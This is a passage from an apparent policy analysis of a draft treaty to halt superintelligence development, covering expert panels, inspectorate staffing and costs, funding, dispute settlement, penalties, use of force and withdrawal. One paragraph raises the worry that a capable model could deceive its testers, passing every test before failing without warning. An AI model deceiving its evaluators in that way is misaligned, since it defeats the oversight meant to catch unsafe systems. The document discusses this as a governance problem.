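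Waiting is also risky because a secret project might build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh that danger against the risks of ending the agreement. If the panel's average risk estimate is 6.7%, another year of research is worthwhile on safety grounds only if it is expected to lower that figure by more than the risk secret projects add during the year. Alignment researchers can estimate how much the research would help, but intelligence services know more about the risk from secret projects. This is a good reason to leave the final decision to the council, even if the treaty requires a certificate from scientists first.

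#### Who chose the experts

The 70% figure might reflect the choice of members more than the quality of the method. Suppose 32 of the 40 members once worked for AI developers, and 26 of them approve the method, but only two of the other eight do. If the panel had 20 members from each group and each group voted in the same proportions as before, support would fall to 53%, and the method would fail a two-thirds test. If 70% of both groups approved, the members' past jobs would not explain the result. The panel should publish this breakdown with the vote.

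Former employees may also be right more often, since they know how large models behave in practice. Engineers from chemical companies made the Montreal Protocol's technology panel more useful because they knew which substitutes worked. Some people leave AI companies because they think the companies are reckless, so a past job does not show which way someone leans. After 15 years, inspectors and alignment researchers whose salaries depend on the halt would also have a reason to find one more problem. Still, people who learned their methods at the same few companies may share blind spots, so their 26 votes are weaker evidence than 26 independent judgments.

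The treaty should bar people from a scientific panel if they would gain financially from its decision, but not merely for having industry experience. The bar should cover former employees who still hold shares or have a job offer, as well as people whose posts depend on the halt.

Members of the UN panel must disclose their interests, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues found no individual declarations in the July report, and the Council on Foreign Relations counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. According to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, while the IPCC has a committee that reviews declarations in confidence. For a decision on superintelligence, the public database is the better model, along with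 a committee that can remove a member from a vote.

Whoever appoints the panel could still decide the outcome by choosing people whose views are known. Drawing members by lot from several hundred qualified experts would make this harder, but the result would then depend partly on luck. If 70% of a large pool approved of the method, a random panel of 40 would reach 30 votes for it about 31% of the time. The treaty could reduce the effect of luck by polling the whole pool and using the smaller panel to examine the arguments.

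#### What to do about the 12

The next step should depend on why the 12 object. If they can name a specific way the method could fail, the panel should commission tests for that failure before anyone votes again. The council could let a monitored project train one slightly larger model without ending the halt. Both sides could write down beforehand what they expect to happen, and the results would show who had predicted better.

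Small steps cannot settle every dispute. Some of the 12 may think the method will work until a model is capable enough to deceive its testers, and will then fail without warning. Every successful test before that point would fit both their view and the majority's equally well. The majority would need other evidence, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings. Without such evidence, a three-quarters rule would rightly keep the halt in place.

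Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could agree between themselves to raise the limits, even if the experts disagreed. A treaty could instead require both the council's approval and a certificate from three-quarters of an independent panel to end the halt. The two powers could then prolong the halt even if the panel was satisfied, but they could not end it without the panel's certificate. Finke's proposed organization for setting the conditions of safe development could issue the certificate, provided that neither power controlled the appointments.

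## Recruiting experts and paying for the secretariat

A scientific panel might meet a few times a year, but the secretariat would need staff at data centres every day. Many of the people it would need currently work for the companies it would monitor.

### The skills an AI agency needs

The CTB would need machine-learning engineers to read training code and chip engineers to tell whether someone had altered a chip. It would also need technicians who know how a data centre should be wired and how much power it should draw. Security specialists would protect the code and models that companies handed over. Experienced inspectors and lawyers are easier to find, because the IAEA and the OPCW have trained them for decades.

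Engineers are harder to hire because private companies pay them much more. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €324.1 million for salaries and benefits in 2026, or about €130,000 for each of roughly 2,500 staff. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Most engineers earn far less than that, and some will accept lower pay for work they think is important. The UK AI Security Institute advertised salaries of up to £145,000 in 2025 and still recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

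A halt would make hiring easier, because companies that could no longer train frontier models would need fewer researchers. Governments would also have a security reason to employ them, since unemployed researchers might join a secret project. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The CTB could also use existing AI models, which would stay legal, to help check training code. But the United States and China would both have to trust the model, and neither is likely to trust one the other built.

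Security rules could be a bigger obstacle than pay. An American top-secret clearance can take many months, and no clearance is valid in both the United States and China. Under American export rules, telling a Chinese citizen about controlled chip technology counts as exporting it to China, even if both people work in the same office. The United States would have to exempt the agency from this rule. Governments can also distrust their own citizens who work for international bodies. The United States investigated the loyalty of Americans employed by the UN from 1953 until 1986, when a federal court ruled against the programme.

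Nationality also affects hiring. The IAEA (2025) looks first for competence and integrity, then considers how much each member state contributes and how widely the agency can recruit across countries. If the CTB did the same, most posts would probably go to American and Chinese nationals, because only their governments would fund it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of non-member states from professional posts. The rule helped the convention's supporters in the US Senate in 1997, since no American could have become an inspector if the United States had stayed out. A halt treaty that copied the rule would exclude Taiwanese engineers, who know more than almost anyone about making advanced AI chips.

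### What existing agencies cost

The IAEA's figures in the table come from its 2026 budget, and the OPCW's budget figure comes from *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The staff numbers are approximate, as are the figures for the other two bodies, which date from around 2025.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, all work | €442.1 million | About 2,500 |
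| IAEA, nuclear verification | €171.4 million | More than 800, including fewer than 300 inspectors |
| OPCW | €83 million | About 500 |
| CTBTO Preparatory Commission | About $130 million | Fewer than 300 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff |

The IAEA's regular budget doesn't cover all its safeguards work. The agency plans to spend €195.8 million on carrying out safeguards in 2026 but needs voluntary contributions for almost a quarter of that. Its programme to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage depends on voluntary contributions for about 85% of its planned spending. Donors can attach conditions to these contributions or stop making them, so an AI agency should not rely on them to fund inspections.

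IAEA inspectors also spend little time at most sites. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 locations, an average of about 11 days each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The MIRI draft calls for continuous on-site verification, which would take far more people.

### An estimate for an AI agency

The following estimate is an illustration, because nobody knows how many data centres would remain after governments had consolidated their chips. It assumes

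- 500 monitored sites;
- two inspectors at every site at all times;
- 1,000 other staff at headquarters and in laboratories;
- €200,000 a year per employee, including travel, equipment and buildings. The IAEA's operating budget comes to about €175,000 per employee.

The agency needs about 5.1 full-time employees to keep one inspector on duty around the clock, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works about 1,720 of them.

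inspectors = 500 × 2 × 5.1 = 5,100

yearly cost = (5,100 + 1,000) × €200,000 = €1.22 billion

The table uses different assumptions. Its figures for visits are based on the IAEA's average of 11 days per site and on 50 days a year in the field for each inspector, which is close to the IAEA's average.

| Change | Inspectors | All staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,100 | 6,100 | €1.22 billion |
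| 200 sites | 2,040 | 3,040 | €0.61 billion |
| 2,000 sites | 20,400 | 21,400 | €4.28 billion |
| Twice the cost per employee | 5,100 | 6,100 | €2.44 billion |
| Visits instead of constant presence | 110 | 1,110 | €0.22 billion |
| Visits to 2,000 sites | 440 | 1,440 | €0.29 billion |

The secretariat's budget depends most on whether inspectors have to stay at the sites. Each additional site costs about €2 million a year if they do, but only about €44,000 if they visit, in which case the number of sites hardly affects the total. Visits alone would not be enough, because a large data centre could finish a forbidden run between them. But if instruments could reliably monitor the chips between visits, the agency would save about €1 billion a year, minus the cost of the instruments. This is a good financial reason for governments to pay for research on monitoring before they sign a treaty.

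At €1.22 billion a year, the agency would cost nearly three times as much as the whole IAEA, but that is still cheap compared with what it would monitor. If the United States and China split the cost evenly, each would pay slightly more per year than the price of the chips in one data centre with 20,000 H100s. Some of this cost might not appear in the CTB's budget, because under the MIRI draft the inspectors who approve training runs represent the American and Chinese governments, which could pay them directly.

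### Hiring before the treaty takes effect

The OPCW had four years to prepare. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission began work in The Hague the next month. Its staff drafted inspection procedures, chose equipment, and recruited and trained the first inspectors. The convention was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, so the staff knew the date about six months in advance. It took effect at the end of April 1997, and inspections began in June.

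The CTBTO's preparatory commission has worked since 1996 without a permanent inspectorate. It trains specialists from national institutes, who would leave their usual jobs if the treaty ever took effect and someone requested an inspection. It tested this system in a large field exercise in Jordan in 2014. An AI agency could keep a similar reserve for challenge inspections, but it could not staff 500 data centres with people who have other jobs.

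MIRI's schedule leaves no time to train inspectors after the treaty takes effect, since they are due at the biggest sites on the first day. The IAEA's introductory course for new inspectors alone takes about three months, so an agency that began hiring that day would be months late. A preparatory commission should start well before the treaty takes effect, when the United States and China begin testing inspection methods together, so that its trainees can take part in the tests.

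Foundations could pay for some of the early work. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that donors set up a provisional body at once instead of waiting years for governments to agree. It would bring experts together, help governments coordinate their rules and publish what it learned. Harris and Deb estimate that American foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third, roughly $100 million, would pay for about a month of the agency in the estimate above, so foundations could fund training courses and prototypes but not an inspectorate.

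Private money has helped a treaty agency before. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million towards an IAEA reserve of reactor fuel on condition that governments also contributed, and they did. But much of the philanthropic money for AI governance comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, some of whom invested early in AI companies. China would have reason to object if American technology investors paid to train the inspectors who would later enter its data centres.

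### Borrowed experts and limits on service

Treaty organizations also borrow specialists from governments. The IAEA accepts "cost-free experts", whose governments pay for them while they work at the agency. More than 20 governments also run support programmes that supply the IAEA with equipment, research and training. The United States started the first in 1977, and since 1980 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, has trained the agency's inspectors to measure nuclear material. An AI agency could similarly borrow engineers from national AI institutes without having to match private salaries itself.

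Borrowed staff may remain loyal to the government that pays them. UNSCOM, the commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, relied heavily on experts on loan from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, put its inspectors on the UN payroll.

Governments can also put pressure on their citizens abroad. In 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN in New York, asked for asylum in the United States. The UN did not renew his contract, partly because he had been on loan, and the International Court of Justice let that outcome stand in 1987. A Chinese engineer on loan to the CTB would know that reporting a Chinese violation could end their career both at the agency and at home. The CTB should therefore hire its own staff to judge evidence, and use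 borrowed staff to design equipment and teach. This does not apply to the American and Chinese inspectors on site, because they openly represent their governments.

The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years, although its members have allowed exceptions. The rule lets people from more countries serve and makes it harder for long-serving officials to run the organization for their own benefit, but it also forces out experienced inspectors. With 5,100 inspectors, a seven-year limit would mean replacing about 730 every year even if nobody left early.

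Limiting how long staff can serve may be worth the drawbacks for machine-learning experts, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly. It makes less sense for people who examine seals or trace missing chips, because they improve with experience. Former staff would also know how the agency catches cheats, which would make them valuable to a company or government that wanted to cheat. If the treaty limits service, it should restrict where people in sensitive posts may work for a few years afterwards, and compensate them for it.

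### Who should pay

Most treaty organizations charge every member a fee called an assessed contribution. The IAEA bases each member's share on the UN scale, which depends mainly on national income, and the United States pays about a quarter. All parties would also pay under MIRI's earlier ISIA draft. Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, only the members of the Executive Council would pay, and the council would decide how to divide the bill. This suits a body that two governments control, and poorer countries would join for free, but two governments are a narrow funding base for an agency the whole world would depend on.

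A levy on chips or computation would move the cost to the industry. Neither MIRI draft includes one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that governments take around 3% of the revenue from AI models, but he wanted to share the money with the public, not pay inspectors. An inspection levy could be far smaller. If the €1.22 billion were spread over an illustrative 20 million H100-equivalents, the levy on each would be €61 a year, or about 0.2% of the price of an H100 in 2025.

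Shipping offers two precedents. Members of the International Maritime Organization pay mostly according to the size of their merchant fleets, so Panama and Liberia are among the largest contributors. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay directly into an international fund that compensates victims of spills. If companies paid a similar levy on AI chips directly to the agency, a government would find it harder to withhold the money, though it could still forbid its companies to pay. But the agency would collect more when there were more chips, so it might hesitate to order their destruction.

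The next table shows how much each arrangement would depend on its largest payer. If a payer that funds a share s of spending stops paying, a reserve equal to one month of spending would cover the gap for 1/s months.

| Who pays | Largest share | Time before a one-month reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China equally | 50% | Two months |
| All parties, on a scale like the IAEA's | About 25% | Four months |
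| All parties, in proportion to their AI chips | About 75% | About six weeks |

The last row uses Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers. Without a cap, charging governments by the chip would make the agency more dependent on the United States than any other formula in the table would, even though it sounds fair.

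### What a major payer can do by withholding money

Both of the main inspection agencies ran short of money in 2025 and 2026. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) attributed the IAEA's "serious liquidity situation" to late payments. By June 2026, the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

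In late November, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its 2026 budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Deutsch reported that the organization would pause operations in December and might have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria. The United States had also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026). The wider UN was also short of money. Its members owed it $1.586 billion on 1 December 2025, and its 2026 budget cut 2,900 posts, the research group IISD reported. The United States paid the UN $725 million in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026).

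These shortfalls could have arisen without anyone wanting weaker inspections. According to *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026), the State Department had described the two agencies as directly advancing American national security. An AI agency could likewise lose its funding in an ordinary budget dispute in Washington, even while the American government supported the treaty.

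When an agency loses funding, inspections suffer early because it cannot quickly cut staff costs, its largest expense. Staff take up 74% of the IAEA's operating budget. If the IAEA lost a quarter of its income and kept everyone, it would have about 1% of its original budget left for travel, equipment and buildings, which would be too little to send inspectors to sites.

Members can also gradually weaken an agency by refusing to raise its budget. The IAEA estimated that it needed 3.8% more in both 2026 and 2027 to keep up with costs, but its members approved no increase, which removed €51 million from its plan for the two years. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) called such budgets real cuts that the agency could not sustain, but supported the next one for the sake of consensus. A frozen budget would affect an AI agency sooner, since the agency would have to keep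 up with new chips and new ways to hide training.

The usual penalty for not paying is weak. Members of the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW can lose their vote once they owe two years of contributions, so a large contributor can do a lot of damage before it loses its vote. It may even gain by withholding payment. The United States built up large debts to the UN in the 1990s and made repayment conditional on reforms. In 1999 it paid just enough to keep its vote in the General Assembly, and in 2000 the other members agreed to lower its maximum share from 25% to 22%.

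Under the MIRI draft, a major payer could probably cripple the CTB within months by withholding its contributions, because Article III sets no penalty for late payment and requires no reserve. Verification between the United States and China would suffer less, because each would still have its own inspectors and intelligence services. Other countries would lose their main source of information. If the United States stopped paying, China could cover the gap, but Americans would then have a reason to distrust the findings of an agency funded only by China.

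The treaty could reduce this leverage with a broader base of payers and a much larger reserve. The EU supports raising the IAEA's reserve to one-twelfth of its yearly budget. A halt agency should have a full year's budget in reserve before the treaty takes effect. That would cover the shortfall for two years if a member that pays half the budget stopped paying, or four years if a member that pays a quarter did. The agency also needs a penalty that works faster than the loss of a vote. It could stop approving new training runs in any country whose payment was more than 90 days late, so that the country's AI companies would press their government to pay.

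## Settling disputes and responding to violations

Suppose a company trains a model in two stages a month apart, each using 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors approve both. The company counts two training runs, each below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A foreign government later counts one illegal run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or argues that the second stage was post-training, for which the limit is 10²³ FLOP. More inspections wouldn't help, because both sides agree on what computation took place but disagree about what the treaty means.

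Other disputes are about facts, such as whether a data centre ran a hidden job. Once the parties know that someone broke the rules, they still have to choose a response. Judges are well suited to deciding what the treaty means and technical experts to establishing facts, while sanctions and force are political decisions. MIRI's drafts leave nearly all of these decisions to the Executive Council. In the table, a dash means that the plan's outline names no body for that function.

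| Plan or organization | Interprets the treaty | Finds a violation | Responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | International AI Tribunal | The commission, which oversees compliance | – |
| CIGI framework convention | Adjudication mechanism | Monitoring agency | Council |
| ISIA draft | Executive Council; agency staff for restricted research | Executive Council, by majority | Executive Council and individual states |
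| MIRI draft | Executive Council; CTB for restricted research | Executive Council, by consensus | Executive Council and individual states |
| OPCW | The members, or the International Court of Justice if both sides agree | Executive Council and conference | Conference, which can refer grave cases to the UN |
| IAEA | Arbitrators | Board of Governors | Board and UN Security Council |
| World Trade Organization | Panels and, until 2019, an appeals body | The same judges | The winning government, with the organization's permission |

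### A tribunal for questions of meaning

*A Narrow Path* would send disputes to its International AI Tribunal. Its summary does not specify which disputes the judges could hear, who could bring a case, who would choose the judges or whether governments would have to obey their rulings. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* also suggests keeping adjudication separate from the political council.

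Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, three arbitrators settle disputes over what the agreement means, and their decision binds both sides. But they cannot reopen a Board finding that the agency cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material. A tribunal for an AI treaty with similar powers could decide how to count the two-stage training run without having to rule on secret data centres.

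Access to the tribunal matters most to companies. If only governments can bring cases, a company must persuade its own government to complain when inspectors refuse its training run. Under the ISIA draft in If Anyone Builds It, a request counts as approved if the agency neither answers nor asks for more time within 30 days, and governments can appeal against excessive delays. The November draft has neither rule.

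If any member can block appointments to a treaty's dispute body, it can stop the body from working, as happened at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members and needed three to hear a case, and every appointment required consensus. The United States, which complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, blocked all new appointments from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left. A government that loses before a WTO panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case to the European Union about nickel exports.

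An AI tribunal would need appointments that no single government can block. Judges of the International Court of Justice, for example, stay in office until someone replaces them. Under the IAEA's agreement, if one side fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the court's president to appoint one.

Neither the United States nor China has a good record of obeying international rulings on security. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for it to comply. In 2016 arbitrators rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, ignored the ruling. However, both countries have complied with many trade rulings, so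 they might accept a tribunal limited to technical questions.

AI agents could make questions of treaty interpretation much more common. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. Such an agent would not start an illegal training run even if an official ordered it to. But it would have to interpret the treaty each time, so the proposal also covers special rules of interpretation and arbitration for these treaties. The proposal would hold states legally responsible for their agents' actions, because a government could otherwise blame an illegal run on software that had misread the text.

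### Who finds a violation

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, any party can complain about another. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is not good enough, the complaining party can go to the Executive Council, which may ask the CTB for more evidence, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. The council then decides whether there was a violation, but it has no deadline for doing so.

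Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused ten days to reply, and they think even five days may be too long for AI. A quick reply may also leave the questions unanswered. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries used the convention's procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own. Under the convention, a member that is still dissatisfied 60 days after asking the OPCW's council for help can request a special session of all the members. The MIRI draft does not provide for any appeal beyond its council.

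Because that council decides by consensus, it could find the United States or China in violation only if the accused country voted against itself. Under the ISIA draft, eight of the 15 council members could find any country in violation, although the accused would still have a vote. Requiring the accused to abstain would not work in a council of two, for the same reason as with challenge inspections, and it can fail in larger bodies too. For example, the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but the council's members have rarely applied the rule.

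The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, handled complaints under their arms treaties in joint commissions that had no judge. In 1983 the United States detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and dismantled the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, talks failed, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Members of a two-member council would probably also acknowledge violations only when relations were good.

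#### The IAEA and Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant. The IAEA's Board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, and did not find it in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and Russia and China, which had abstained in September, voted in favour. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant became public.

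The Board's second finding against Iran passed by 19 votes to 3 on 12 June 2025. It had less support than the first, and this time Russia and China opposed it. The Board did not immediately refer the case to the Security Council, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it. But the attack shows that a frightened government may not wait for a collective procedure to finish.

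Politics also affects what the Board treats as a breach, because the IAEA's Statute does not define non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. A halt treaty could reduce this discretion by listing acts that always count as violations, such as running an unregistered cluster above a certain size.

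#### The OPCW and Syria

The OPCW took just as long to penalize Syria. In March 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Ltamenah. That autumn Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN-OPCW inquiry that had been identifying who carried out such attacks. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify attackers itself. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for the Ltamenah attack in April 2020, and in July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and related sites.

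After Syria missed the deadline, the conference of all members voted on 21 April 2021, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organization. Syria remained bound by the convention. The penalty did little to change its behaviour, and inspectors got much better cooperation only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

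#### A finding without a veto

The Syrian case shows that an organization can establish facts even when a great power blocks punishment. A halt treaty could do the same by having an independent panel decide by majority, with no veto, whether a country had violated the treaty. The United States and China would keep their vetoes over collective penalties. A finding against China would not force China to do anything, but other governments could rely on it when deciding on their own sanctions. Both powers would dislike being unable to block a public verdict, though probably less than being unable to block a penalty.

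Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to coordinate their AI research while auditing each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the United States would be able to audit at least 98.5% of China's chips, and that China would have similar access, so each would know if the other cheated. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that both countries would still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. This is a good objection, because two governments can look at the same power readings and disagree about whether they show illegal training, and other countries would not have the readings.

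### Penalties

When the MIRI draft's council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Scher and colleagues also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for this, but under the convention the conference of all members decides on sanctions, while the draft gives this power to two governments. An order to surrender chips might work against a small country that imports all its hardware, but nobody could enforce one against the United States or China without their cooperation.

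*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests building some penalties into the hardware. Authorities could revoke the licence a chip needs to operate, or the chip could shut itself down after exceeding a limit on computation. These penalties would be quick and would not depend on other countries giving up profitable trade. But the necessary chips do not exist yet, and whoever issued the licences would have great power over everyone who used the chips.

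The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a participating state complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes out of 15, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, though Russia and China refused to recognize them.

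A halt treaty could make a set of penalties automatic after a finding of violation unless the council agreed to cancel them. This would stop one power from protecting an ally by doing nothing. The procedure could not force that power to apply the penalties, so it would work best against states that both the United States and China wanted to restrain.

### Force as a last resort

Article XII of both MIRI drafts lets a party take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is working, or about to start working, towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The target can be inside or outside the coalition. The measures include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a data centre.

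The article sets several conditions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first.
- It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government.

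The other parties promise not to treat an action that meets these conditions as aggression or retaliate against it. The Executive Council reviews each action and can penalize the attacker if the action was unjustified.

These limits are weaker than they look. The duty to try other measures first does not apply in "time-sensitive situations", and 20,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in 35 hours, so almost any suspected run would count as time-sensitive. The attacker must explain itself in public but need not publish its evidence. Under the ISIA draft, training that exceeds the limits without authorization automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids arguments about intent, but a government could cite a careless company's slightly oversized run as grounds for an attack. Only the test of proportionality would rule that attack out.

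#### Self-defence and the UN Charter

Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Charter generally forbids force between states unless the Security Council authorizes it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a first strike against an imminent attack. The traditional test is that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada.

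A training run is not an armed attack, and its developers may intend no harm. The closest precedent also goes against the draft. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Supporters of Article XII can reply that self-defence would be impossible once a superintelligence existed, so a state has to act earlier. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, this is a serious moral argument. But governments could make the same argument about many future threats. The United States made a version of it before invading Iraq in 2003, and then found no stockpiles of banned weapons there.

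The treaty could not by itself change the law on the use of force, because obligations under the UN Charter override those in other treaties. The parties' promise not to retaliate might count as advance consent to an attack, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can give such consent, and a government under attack would surely try to withdraw it. States outside the treaty would not have consented at all. The Security Council can authorize force against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an attack, which is a much safer legal basis, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto the authorization.

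#### Escalation and pretext

The most dangerous case is an attack by one nuclear power on another. If American missiles were flying towards a data centre in China, Chinese commanders would have minutes to guess whether a wider attack was coming, and a treaty clause would not reassure them. A government could also use Article XII as a pretext to damage a rival's technology industry, citing intelligence that nobody else could check.

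Scher and colleagues answer that states will do what they think necessary for their survival, regardless of what a treaty permits. In MIRI's summary, the agreement "acknowledges" a right to attack facilities that are developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think stating this openly deters governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence, and lets the treaty limit what attackers may do. They also hope the short deadlines for disputes will persuade governments to wait for a ruling.

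The reply is persuasive about deterrence but much less so about limits on attacks. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it could veto any finding by the Executive Council that the attack was unjustified. The Council's review could restrain only parties other than the United States and China, and only when those two agreed. The independent panel suggested above should therefore review attacks too, and an attacker should have to give it the evidence in confidence.

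### Leaving the treaty

A party to the MIRI draft may withdraw if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests, after giving 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Non-Proliferation Treaty three months. During the notice period, the departing state must disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond those they found in earlier treaties.

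North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why notice periods need careful wording. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the decision one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it declared that it had only that one day of notice left to serve, and it withdrew. The Security Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea for its nuclear programme until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. A halt treaty should require a state that resumes a suspended withdrawal to serve the full notice period again.

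A government that leaves the treaty to build superintelligence will not hand over its chips. The duty to do so would still be useful, because a refusal would expose the government's plans months before its withdrawal took effect. But the duty could also discourage countries from joining, since they could never leave with their AI industry intact. The draft has no rule for what happens if the United States or China withdraws, so a literal reading would leave the other to govern the coalition alone.

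Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, require several countries to keep renewing each chip's licence, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. These measures would work without the departing state's cooperation, but a rival could also use a switch in an unrelated crisis.

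### Could a tribunal rule in time?

A cluster of 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 would complete a run a hundred times larger in the same time. The table shows how much of a 29-day run would be finished by the end of the process if someone complained on the first day and the process took as long as it did in each example.

| Procedure | Time | Share of the run finished |
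|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, emergency order in the LaGrand case (1999) | 1 day | 3% |
| MIRI draft, deadline for clarification | 5 days | 17% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, deadline for clarification | 10 days | 34% |
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Saiga* judgment (1997) | 21 days | 72% |
| OPCW, from the Ltamenah attacks to Syria's suspension | 4 years | All |

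International judges can work quickly enough if their rules require it. When a state asks for the release of a detained ship, the law of the sea tribunal must hold a hearing within 15 days and rule within 14 days after the hearing. But few complaints would come on the first day of a training run. If intelligence services took two weeks to notice the run, a judgment as fast as the one in the *Saiga* case would come almost a week after the run had finished.

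A fast order is also useless if the losing side ignores it. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The court issued its order the next day, and Arizona executed him that evening.

The solution for declared data centres is to stop the run before ruling on the complaint. The CTB can already pause a declared run if the model shows worrying abilities, but Article XI provides no general pause while a complaint is pending. The treaty could add one, lasting up to 30 days, for any complaint that an independent panel found plausible. Inspectors on site could confirm that the run had stopped, and the developer could save a copy of the model so that it could resume the run if it won the case.

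A 21-day pause would be cheap. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $1 million for 1,000 idle chips and about $20 million for 20,000. To discourage complaints meant to harass, the treaty could make the complaining government pay this cost if its complaint failed.

No tribunal could enforce a pause at a secret site or against a government that refused to obey. The other parties would then have only days to choose between sanctions and force, which is too little time for a full trial. An emergency panel could still examine the evidence within 48 hours, as a check on any intelligence service calling for an attack.

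## Inside or outside the United Nations

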